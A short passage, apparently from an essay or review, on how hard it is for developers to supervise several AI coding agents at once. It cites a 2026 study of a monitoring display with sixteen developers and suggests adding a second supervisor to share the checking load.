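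Better software may reduce part of the workload. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a display for supervising several coding agents at once. Sixteen developers did matched tasks with and without it. The researchers concluded that making parallel work easier to coordinate and monitor does not by itself make the agents' work easier to check. Checking is much of what developers find hard, so such a display could leave them with most of the strain.

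None of these studies tested adding staff, although control room operators need someone to take over before they can have a break. A second supervisor would halve what each person has to check, as long as the employer doesn't add more agents.
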